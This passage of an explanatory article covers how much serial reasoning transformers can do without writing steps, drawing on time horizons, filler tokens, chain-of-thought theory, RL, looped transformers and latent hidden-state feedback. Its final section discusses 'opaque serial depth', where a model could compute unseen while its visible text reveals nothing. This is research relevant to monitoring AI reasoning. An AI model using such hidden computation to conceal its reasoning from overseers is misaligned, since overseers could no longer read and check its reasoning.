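Hop counts cover only one kind of problem, while the no-CoT time horizon covers many. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes 50 per cent of the time without writing any reasoning. To estimate it, researchers collect problems that take people different amounts of time, fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, and find where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 3.0 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

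A later test of Astra used 37 benchmarks. The 31 that need only a single-token answer gave an estimated horizon of between 8 minutes and 1 hour. The other six allow longer answers, such as code.

The suite was too easy to show where Astra's horizon lies. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and few of the problems would take a person hours. Without enough failures on long tasks, the fitted curve was nearly flat. It crossed 50 per cent at 2.5 hours, but the interval around that estimate started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

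To bring the curve down, the researchers invented ten more benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The estimate depends heavily on how many benchmarks they invent. The median is 1.1 hours with one and 16 minutes with 20.

One critic objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks. The existing results would be compatible with a success rate of around 50 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, in which case the one-hour upper limit comes entirely from assuming a score of zero. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many puzzles that take people only minutes, so harder versions that it always fails must exist. They probably do, but a fair sample of long tasks wouldn't necessarily consist of them. The critic thinks Astra has no well-defined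 horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. A fit that leaves out the ten saturated benchmarks gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because the fit discards the tasks that Astra does best.

Even the lower end of the estimate would be a notable improvement. Before Astra, the no-CoT horizon had been doubling about once a year. An increase from 3 minutes to 8 is 1.4 doublings, and from 3 to 19 is 2.6. But the intervals for the two models overlap, so their scores on the same benchmarks are better evidence. Astra beat GPT-5.5 on 17 of 18 reasoning, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, and both had perfect scores on the other.

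| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 84% | 97% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, working out a rule for changing coloured grids | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number grid with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

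The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to whether Astra can do it without writing down its reasoning. Its horizon in human time is about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but about 15 seconds on KenKen. A hard number puzzle can need a long chain of dependent steps even if a person can solve it in a few minutes. A competition problem may take a person half an hour mostly because the right idea is hard to find, and a model that recognises the idea immediately may have only a few steps left.

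This also helps explain why Astra can do ten look-ups in a row on one benchmark but only four or five hops on the tester's questions. If a prompt lists all the links, a network can join them in pairs, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's path-finding construction, so ten look-ups take far fewer than ten rounds. It can't do this when it must recall the facts from its weights and each look-up depends on the result of the previous one.

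The tasks that Astra completes 80 per cent of the time are also much shorter than those it completes half the time. They are about a minute long if the estimate leaves out the invented benchmarks, and a minute and a half if it includes them. The 80 per cent horizon hardly depends on the disputed assumption, and it is more relevant to anyone who needs the answer to be right.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens carry no information about the problem. A prompt might, for example, have the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question. The model processes each number through all its layers, which gives it extra space for intermediate results that the final position can use through attention. But the model processes all these tokens in parallel, so a hundred of them allow much more parallel computation but, unlike a chain of thought, add almost no serial depth.

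Astra scored 77.1 per cent on competition mathematics without filler tokens. Its accuracy rose over that baseline by 2.1 percentage points with 10 filler tokens, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500. The benefit had levelled off by 1,000 tokens, with a gain of 11.6 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 500 filler tokens added 3.7 points to a score of 89.4 per cent.

Astra therefore failed some mathematics problems because it lacked room for parallel work. The same layers could solve more problems when they had more positions. A better no-CoT score does not necessarily mean that a model can take more steps in a row. Earlier models had difficulty using filler tokens. According to Balesni and colleagues, Pfau and colleagues could train models to use them in place of written reasoning, but only with a particular mixture of examples with and without chain of thought.

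### Why did Astra improve?

OpenAI may have trained Astra on some of the benchmark problems. The tester suspected this at first and wrote new questions partly to check. Astra's results on those questions make such training an unlikely explanation for its multi-hop ability, but it could still have raised some benchmark scores. For mathematics, the gain from filler tokens is weak evidence that it didn't, because a model that remembers an answer shouldn't need extra tokens to work it out.

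Even new questions can have shortcuts. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the inventor without first identifying the city. If Astra had only guessed this way, describing the city less directly should have made little difference, but its accuracy fell from 100 to 20 per cent. The longer wording may have caused some of the drop, but Astra probably followed at least part of the chain. The sake question is weaker evidence. Astra's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the flag was added, but the flag, the drink and the grain are so closely associated that the model could have skipped a hop.

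Better recall could also explain a large part of the improvement. If each hop succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n hops succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that gets half of its chains right at 2.5 hops, the middle of Sol's range, has a p of about 0.76. At 4.5 hops, the middle of Astra's range, p is about 0.86. A fairly modest gain on each hop would be enough to explain the whole difference. Asking both models for each fact separately, as Biran and colleagues did with older models, would test this. Recall cannot explain the improvement on ARC-AGI-2, however, because the puzzle provides the grids and the rule is new.

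The remaining explanation is Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its hidden state through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token, although OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use. A loop would let a model return to its early layers after finding a bridge entity. Biran and colleagues did this by hand in older models and corrected a third or more of the failures. Looping could help a great deal with multi-hop questions even if Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, because the second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in layers it has already run.

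OpenAI says the improvement comes from a more capable model, not from looping. The tester found this unsatisfying because a more capable model would still need some mechanism for retrieving and combining more facts in one pass. A better-trained model might do this without looping by storing more of its facts in both early and late layers, so that it can more often retrieve the second fact after finding the first. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a model of the same size, trained on the same data, that passes through each layer only once.

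## Does writing the steps out fill the gap?

Astra had to answer all of those questions without writing anything first. A model that is allowed to write out its steps can work through much longer chains of reasoning, because each token it writes is fed back into the network's first layer.

### How a written token adds depth

Within a forward pass, results only move from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced, at its own position in the text and at earlier ones, but it can't use anything from layer 30. But the model uses the top layer's output to choose the next token, and that token enters the first layer on the next forward pass, so the first layer then starts from a result that took all the layers to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

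A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore do up to about T × L layers of work in a row. With the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, 100 tokens allow a chain of about 6,200 layers. Suppose a 60-layer model needs five layers to work out one month of the loan. Without writing anything down, it can work out at most 12 months before it has to answer. If it writes down each balance, it needs five layers for each new month and can continue as long as it has room to write.

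T × L is an upper limit, and a model may get much less serial computation from writing T tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while the hidden state behind it holds thousands of numbers. Later positions can read that hidden state through attention, but only at a higher layer, so a chain of computation that doesn't pass through the written tokens can be at most L layers long.

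In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this to explain an older result by Wei and colleagues. When a model wrote an equally long row of dots instead of its working, it did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no results back to the first layer. Astra's filler tokens added almost no depth for the same reason.

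### What more steps make possible

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks from school mathematics: evaluating an expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. To fit every number into one token, they kept only its remainder after division by a prime. If the prime is 7, a written solution might be:

(3 + 5) × 4 − 6 = 1 × 4 − 6 = 4 − 6 = 5

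Each step does one operation and copies the rest, so no single step is hard. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answer directly for expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. The proof assumes that TC⁰, the class that contains what such a transformer can compute in one pass, differs from NC¹. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out the full solution for an expression of any length. Four layers are enough for the equations, where each step only eliminates one variable.

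In general, a model's gain from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out this gain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* for step counts that grow with log n, with n, and with a fixed power of n.

If the number of steps grows only with log n, the steps add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem that they would help with. Li and colleagues proved that, if a network's numbers have a fixed decimal point, it is still limited to TC⁰ after log n steps. For an input of 1,000 bits, log n is about ten. If the model writes a 0 or a 1 at each of ten steps, it can produce only 1,024 different chains. A wide circuit could check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written, so more parallel work can replace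 the ten steps. With 1,000 steps there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, far too many to check this way.

The five cups from earlier show why depth isn't enough here. Combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes ten rounds, and writing ten tokens gives the model plenty of depth for that. But the first round alone produces 512 rearrangements, and ten tokens can't record them all.

With n steps, the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. The same method works for any finite automaton. It is slower than the 45-layer solution, since 1,024 swaps take 1,024 forward passes instead of one, but a small network can do it for any number of swaps.

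If the number of steps can grow with any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer adds up all the past moves to find where the head is, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote then.

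Li and colleagues similarly showed that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. Suppose a circuit has two input bits, inverts the first, and then tests whether the inverted bit and the second bit are both 1. On the input 01, the model writes 1 for the inverted bit and 1 for the test. At each step, attention fetches the values the gate needs, and the small network combines them. The model stores the circuit's wiring in its encodings of positions in the text, so this construction, unlike Merrill and Sabharwal's, needs different weights for each input length.

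| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Problems in TC⁰ | Odd or even number of ones |
| About n | Every finite automaton, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Order of five cups after n swaps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Output of an arbitrary circuit |

In principle, more steps never stop helping. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that increasing the number of steps from r to r¹·⁰¹, or to any other power of r above 1, makes new problems solvable, provided r is at least the input length n. Earlier results gave only a coarser comparison, between r and r⁹ steps. The proof sharpens it by lengthening the inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input. Unlike most results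 about TC⁰, this one doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems assume a slightly modified network and an idealised kind of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. For example, a problem that takes n³ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of 1,000.

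### Do networks learn to use the steps?

Li and colleagues used small transformers to test whether written steps help simply because they give a network more correct results to learn from. They trained some networks to predict the intermediate results at each position of the input, but never fed those results back in. On rearrangements of five objects, shallow networks trained this way mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than picking one of the five at random. Networks that used the written steps as input solved the task well. The networks therefore needed the extra computation, not just the extra information.

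The shallow networks did well at adding numbers modulo 7, a task that can be done in parallel, even without feeding the results back, as long as the inputs were fairly short. Written steps helped most on the problems that theorists believe to be serial, as the theory predicts.

When Feng and colleagues trained networks to give only the answers to arithmetic, equations and two other kinds of problem, the networks mostly scored below 60 per cent. Networks trained on enough worked examples learned to write out full solutions, and they could also solve longer problems than those in training.

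Both teams supplied the working. A base model gets most of its training from text that nobody wrote to teach it how to reason.

### Why text prediction can teach reasoning at all

Prystawski, Li and Goodman found that written steps help when the training data link only neighbouring facts. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises their explanation as a journey through a network of related ideas, from what the prompt mentions to the answer.

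Suppose weather reports say that the river is high on 80 per cent of rainy days. Ferry notices say that the ferry company cancels 90 per cent of crossings when the river is high and 10 per cent when it isn't. No text mentions rain and the ferry together. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, the chance of a cancellation on a rainy day is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The model has never seen this figure, so if it has to answer immediately, it may fall back on how often the ferry company cancels crossings overall. If it first writes whether the river is high and then whether the ferry runs, it needs only the two relationships it has learned, and over many attempts it will predict a cancellation 74 per cent of the time. If the newspapers had often reported on rain and the ferry together, the model could have learned the figure directly, and writing the middle step would not improve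 its prediction.

This also fits the experiment with invented people in the previous section, where models could combine separately learned facts when they wrote out the steps, but not without writing out the steps. Text contains many such local links, because an author usually discusses a few closely related things at a time.

The same text is a poor guide to when a model should write out its steps. An invoice for 37 chairs at 48 euros each gives the total, 1,776, without showing the multiplication. Next-token training penalises a model that would write 40 × 37 = 1,480 first, because the invoice doesn't include that step. Predicting the invoice perfectly means giving the total immediately, even if the multiplication is too long for one forward pass. Textbooks show some working, but their authors leave out the steps they expect readers to fill in.

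Training on worked solutions makes a large difference. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) cites a study in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The model solved 20.6 per cent of problems when it wrote the steps, and 5.2 per cent when it was trained to write only the answer. Kurtulush also cites evidence that written reasoning used to help only in large models. In Google's LaMDA family of base models, writing the steps beat answering immediately on the same kind of problem only at about 68 billion parameters.

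Sometimes a model needs only a hint to use what it has learned. Li and colleagues note that the instruction "let's think step by step" improves results without any worked example, and that even examples with incorrect reasoning can help. Such prompts make the model continue the kind of document that includes written-out steps, much as the opening "Okay" did for Olmo. They can't be teaching the method, because they don't show a correct example of it.

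*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) presents a more sceptical view, arguing on theoretical grounds that asking a model to reason only constrains it to imitate patterns of reasoning from its pretraining text. The model may therefore generalise badly and can imitate fallacies too. Imitated steps still do the calculation if each one is right, so the two views differ mainly over unfamiliar problems. Feng and colleagues' networks did generalise to longer problems, but they were trained on narrow tasks with thousands of clean examples of the method. A language model that learned from incomplete, inconsistent worked examples may well do worse.

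### Does RL add reasoning or bring it out?

RL can make up for missing text, because it rewards any steps that lead to the right answer, including steps nobody has published. It doesn't add layers, so it can't make a forward pass deeper, but it can change what a model writes and how much. The theorems show that the amount matters. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new reasoning or only gets them to use what they learned in pretraining.

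Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt, and RL raises that chance to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

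Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way. The trained model is far better for getting a single answer, even though it can no longer solve four of the problems. The base model's lead at 32 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right.

A high pass@k may also come from guessing. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A comparison at very large k is therefore weak evidence about reasoning unless someone reads the working, as Yue and colleagues did.

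The test can also miss abilities a model has. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. A report that a base model "never" solved a problem therefore shows only that its success rate is low.

The ProRL experiments (2025) tested whether earlier studies had stopped training too soon. After much longer RL on a wider range of tasks, a small model solved problems that its base model failed on every attempt. This makes it unlikely that RL always narrows what a model can do. But the base model may be able to solve those problems so rarely that the test missed it, and the results don't show whether the new solutions came from RL or from partial methods in the pretraining text.

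Researchers have to control what a model reads to find out where an ability comes from. They can train a small model from scratch on artificial problems, or repeat only mid-training, a late stage of next-token training on selected text. The experiment that replaced "Okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's training mixture used the second method. Training from scratch allows a stricter test, because researchers can include single operations in pretraining, leave out long combinations of them, and see whether RL produces those combinations. Such a test can establish cause and effect, but a small model trained on artificial problems may not learn the same way as a large one trained on the web.

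Part of the disagreement may come from how success rates multiply. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each decision to 99 per cent, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. The solution would almost certainly look new in a test with 128 attempts, even though the base model could already make every decision in it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL's gain came from about 4 per cent of positions is consistent with this explanation. On long problems, pass@k therefore can't distinguish a new ability from many small improvements to old ones.

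### When written reasoning does not help

Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three models that have no hidden reasoning phase. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens for written reasoning, but for direct answers the limit was 32 on most benchmarks, 64 on competition mathematics and 256 on programming.

| Change in accuracy with written reasoning, in percentage points | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
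|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| Competition mathematics | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Hard school science questions | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Programming | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Writing out the steps helped most on problems with many steps. On grade-school problems with one calculation, the largest model got 54 per cent right without written steps and 98 per cent with them. On those with seven or more calculations, it got 7 per cent right without written steps and 93 per cent with them. That last group had only 14 problems, but a larger sample of competition mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

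When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the mathematics problems, the benefit of writing stayed between 60 and 65 points, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. But the models that wrote also got far more computation, so the experiment can't show that serial depth in particular made the difference. Li and colleagues' experiment, where some networks learned the steps but couldn't use them as input, is better evidence about serial depth.

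The exam and science results are harder to interpret. Perhaps recalling a fact takes so few steps that writing them out adds nothing. But the models already got 82 to 95 per cent of the science questions right without writing out steps, so they had little room to improve, and they may have seen some of the questions in training. An early version of Kurtulush's paper reported that reasoning greatly lowered scores on these benchmarks, but this was a scoring error. The scoring program took the first capital letter in the model's text as its answer, which was often the "A" of the first option it discussed.

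A larger analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which Kurtulush summarises, similarly found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. It covered more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On the exam benchmark, 95 per cent of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. Even on symbolic steps, models that wrote out their work did worse than dedicated software.

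The smallest model's loss on programming is still unexplained. Because a function is itself a long piece of writing, the programming test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first.

Writing out the steps also doesn't help a model that sticks with a wrong line of reasoning. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* cites work by Saparov and He in which models tended to follow one line of reasoning and struggled to explore several.

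### Can transformers compute parity?

Kurtulush also claims that transformers provably cannot compute parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones), "regardless of scale". The paper uses this claim to help explain why written reasoning didn't improve the science scores, but the claim is wrong for the kind of attention that language models use.

Kurtulush cites Michael Hahn's proof in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), which concerns hard attention, where each attention head uses only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that setting a small share of the bits in the right way can make every head attend to them, so that the network ignores almost all the others. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the output. Language models instead use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. An average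 of the bits gives the number of ones if the network knows how long the string is.

Hahn also proved a result for soft attention: changing one bit in a string of length n changes the output by at most about 1/n. Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that this limits a network's confidence, not its accuracy. They built a two-layer transformer that correctly determines whether a string of any length has an odd or even number of ones. The first layer counts the ones and marks the position with that number, so for 10110 it marks position 3. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. The probability the network assigns to the right answer is always above one half, though only slightly for long strings. They also showed that normalising the numbers inside the network can make it as confident as desired.

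Their network had to be given the length of the string in advance, which a language model reading from left to right doesn't have. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, avoided this and other unrealistic assumptions by using four layers. They also proved that a single layer of fixed size can't compute parity for every length, because its output doesn't depend strongly enough on individual bits. The one-layer solution described earlier works only if the small network in that layer grows with the input.

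A weaker version of Kurtulush's claim is true. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth fails at parity on long enough strings if its numbers have a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware. But that result isn't relevant to a short science question. Kurtulush's own table lists parity among the problems that a forward pass can handle, and a second model that classified the science questions agreed with the parity label for only 1.5 per cent of them. The measured scores don't depend on the claim.

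Training a network to compute parity is much harder than choosing its weights by hand. Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn parity from strings and their labels, even though suitable weights exist. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained networks on the correct state after every bit, and these did learn parity, but their solutions were fragile. A model that writes the running parity after each bit avoids both problems, because it only has to combine the next bit with the last token it wrote.

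## Can a different architecture add serial depth?

An ordinary transformer can return a finished result to its first layer only by writing it as a token. Some newer designs feed the hidden state back directly. A looped transformer runs its hidden state through the same layers again before it writes a token. Latent feedback passes the final hidden state from one token's forward pass to the next.

### Why transformers lack this feedback

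During training, the hardware can compute a layer for every position in a text at once, so a 60-layer network processes a text of 8,192 tokens in 60 sequential steps.

If the first layer also needed the last layer's result from the previous position, the hardware would have to finish all 60 layers for one token before starting the next. That would take 8,192 × 60 = 491,520 rounds. The total arithmetic would be about the same, but most of the processors would be idle while they waited. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaving out this connection has no benefit once training is over. A model generating text has to finish each token before starting the next anyway.

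Recurrent networks have a form of this feedback because they carry a state from each position to the next. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps with no readable result in between. For a network with L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound this depth at O((L + T) log D) if the network is recurrent and O(L(log T + log D)) if it is a standard transformer. A chain of computation in a recurrent network can move up a layer or along to the next token, but never back down, so with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens it can be about 1,060 steps long.

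Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, train quickly because their updates can be combined in pairs, like the swaps of the five cups. A shallow parallel calculation can therefore give the same result as applying the updates in order, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when it runs one token at a time. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's suspicion that an architecture parallel enough for fast training will have limited serial depth.

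### Looped transformers

Looping avoids the training problem because the extra passes add layers while still letting the model process all positions in parallel. Two passes through 22 layers take 44 rounds of computation, however long the text is.

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that it could vary the number of repetitions. After each repetition, a small trained function gave every position a probability of stopping. The network added up these probabilities for each position and stopped working on it once the sum passed a threshold or the network reached a maximum number of steps.

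Looping suits calculations that repeat the same step. The 60-layer model from the previous section needs five layers for each month of the loan, so it can work out 12 months in one pass, but it has to learn the monthly calculation 12 times, once for each group of five layers. If it runs its layers four times, it can reach 48 months with the same weights. A model with five layers could in principle work out 12 months by running them 12 times, and it would have to learn the calculation only once.

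A fixed number of loops gives a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit still applies to long enough inputs. A model could avoid this limit only if the number of loops grew with the length of the input.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, runs layers 1 to 22 twice, feeding the output of layer 22 back into layer 1. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two passes as the best compromise, because more passes helped only slightly and made training much slower and less stable. Training the model with the loop from the start also worked much better than adding the loop to a finished model.

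The base model scored 92.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics and 53.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Its predecessor, which had about the same number of parameters, scored 85.9 and 36.2 per cent. But the company had also enlarged and improved the training data, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the loop.

Looping saves memory for weights but not computation, and it needs more memory for the text. A language model stores the results that attention will need from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The second pass produces different results from the first, so the model stores both sets. When Boss Zhipin made the passes share one set, memory use halved but performance fell. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the doubled peak memory kept the model from handling agent tasks on Apple computers, even after he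 fixed several software bugs. Processing the prompt in smaller pieces let it handle texts 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities, uses more passes. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They made the larger model partway through training by doubling the smaller one's stack of layers (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026). With four passes, the two models matched standard transformers of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

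After each pass, a small network called an exit gate outputs a probability of stopping. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three passes. The chance of having stopped by then is 0.2 after one pass, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84 after three. If the threshold is 0.7, the model uses the result of the third pass.

Ordinary training tends to make such a gate always choose the last pass. Later passes predict slightly better at first, so the gate gives them more probability, and they receive more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues countered this with a term that rewards spreading the probability over all the passes. They then trained the gate separately to continue only when another pass had noticeably improved the prediction. But according to Raschka, the released code runs all four passes before picking one, so stopping early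 saves no computation there.

### What looping improves

Looping seems to improve how well a model uses its knowledge, but not how much it can store. In Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This would make sense if models fail two-hop questions partly because they find the first fact too late to look up the second.

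More loops also help some tasks more than others. Raschka describes a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, whose developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. On a test of everyday common sense, the benefit mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while grade-school mathematics and programming continued to improve with more. Because the weights stayed the same, this is better evidence that looping helps than a comparison between two separately trained models. But extra loops add computation, and neither the mathematics nor the programming benchmark measures serial steps alone.

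Running the same layers twice does less than twice as many distinct layers could, and *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) cautions that the two are not equivalent. This is because a looped model has to use the same weights for both passes, while an ordinary model can use its upper layers for different work.

Comparing Ouro with larger models by parameter count also understates how much computation it uses. Four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through a 10-billion-parameter model, so matching an 8-billion-parameter model saves memory but not computation.

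SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, made a fairer comparison. It ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the network narrower to offset the extra computation. It also added expert sub-networks to restore the total number of parameters, and kept the memory for earlier tokens about the same. SMELT estimates that looping needs 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the 50 to 90 per cent that Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, attributes to earlier studies. Because the estimate is based on text prediction, it could miss a larger benefit on problems that need many serial steps.

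### Feeding hidden states forward

Latent feedback lets the amount of unwritten computation grow with every token. An early form was Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta. After each forward pass in its reasoning phase, Coconut feeds the whole final hidden state, a list of numbers, back into the first layer as the next input instead of writing a token.

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, writes ordinary text and feeds back the hidden state as well. The input for the next forward pass is

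uₜ = (Wᴴhₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(Wᴳeₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the final hidden state from the previous pass, and eₜ is the list of numbers representing the token the model has just written. The network multiplies them by the learned matrices Wᴴ and Wᴳ, respectively. Then σ maps each number in the token's result to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. If the hidden state gives (2, −4, 1) and the token gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the next input is (1.8, −0.4, 0.5). The token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. These steps add less than 1 per cent to the computation for each new token.

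Training is harder, because the true hidden state at each position depends on all the positions before it. Wang and colleagues approximate it with several parallel passes over the same text:

- The first pass is ordinary training, with plain tokens as input.
- For the second pass, they move every final hidden state one position to the right and combine it with the token there. They then run the whole text through the network again.
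- A third pass does the same with the hidden states from the second.

In the third pass, the input for the fifth token includes the fourth token's hidden state from the second pass, which drew on the third token's hidden state from the first pass. Information from a hidden state can therefore move two positions along this route. With 60 layers, three passes take 180 rounds, far fewer than the 491,520 needed for exact training on 8,192 tokens. In each pass, the network still learns to predict the next token of the text.

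The extra passes take a lot of compute, so the team used only one pass for the first three-quarters of training. In one experiment, they used two passes for the rest. This worked at the trained length, but predictions became unstable when the feedback ran for longer. Using three passes for 3 per cent of training fixed the problem, and the model then stayed stable through 30 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

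They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. They report that these models matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The table shows results after further training to follow instructions. Mathematics scores are the share of problems solved in one attempt, and programming scores are the share solved in at least one of three attempts.

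| Model and training text | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | 67.9% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| The same model, feedback on | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| The same, reading the prompt twice | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 41.7% |
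| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The second and third rows use the same weights, so the difference between them is the effect of feedback while the model writes. Feedback added 3.1 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, less than one point on programming, and nothing on competition mathematics. More of the improvement on HumanEval came from the changed training than from using feedback afterwards. Reading the prompt twice helped on all four benchmarks, and it does deepen the computation before the first word of the answer.

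The full-bandwidth model in the table also took 1.28 times as much computation to pretrain as a standard model on the same text, and a stronger version took 1.5 times as much. Much of the advantage therefore disappears if developers can use the extra computation to train a standard model on more text. The advantage matters more if usable text is running out.

### More opaque depth with the same total depth

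Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback provides "no added asymptotic depth at decoding time". A model that writes out its steps can already perform roughly T × L layers of computation in sequence, and latent feedback does not raise that limit.

Latent feedback still increases opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points. The model writes a token at each step, but the hidden state is also fed back from the last layer to the first, so a chain can continue across steps without passing through a token.

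In the loan example, if a model can compute 12 months in one forward pass, a standard model has to write the balance for month 12 before it can compute month 24. A full-bandwidth model could in principle write "Let me work this out" while its hidden state advanced the balance by another 12 months with every token. Both models would do the same number of serial steps, but a reader would see the intermediate balances only in the standard model's output.

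The bounds from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, together with Sheffield and colleagues' rule for loops, allow a rough comparison. The last column omits logarithmic factors.

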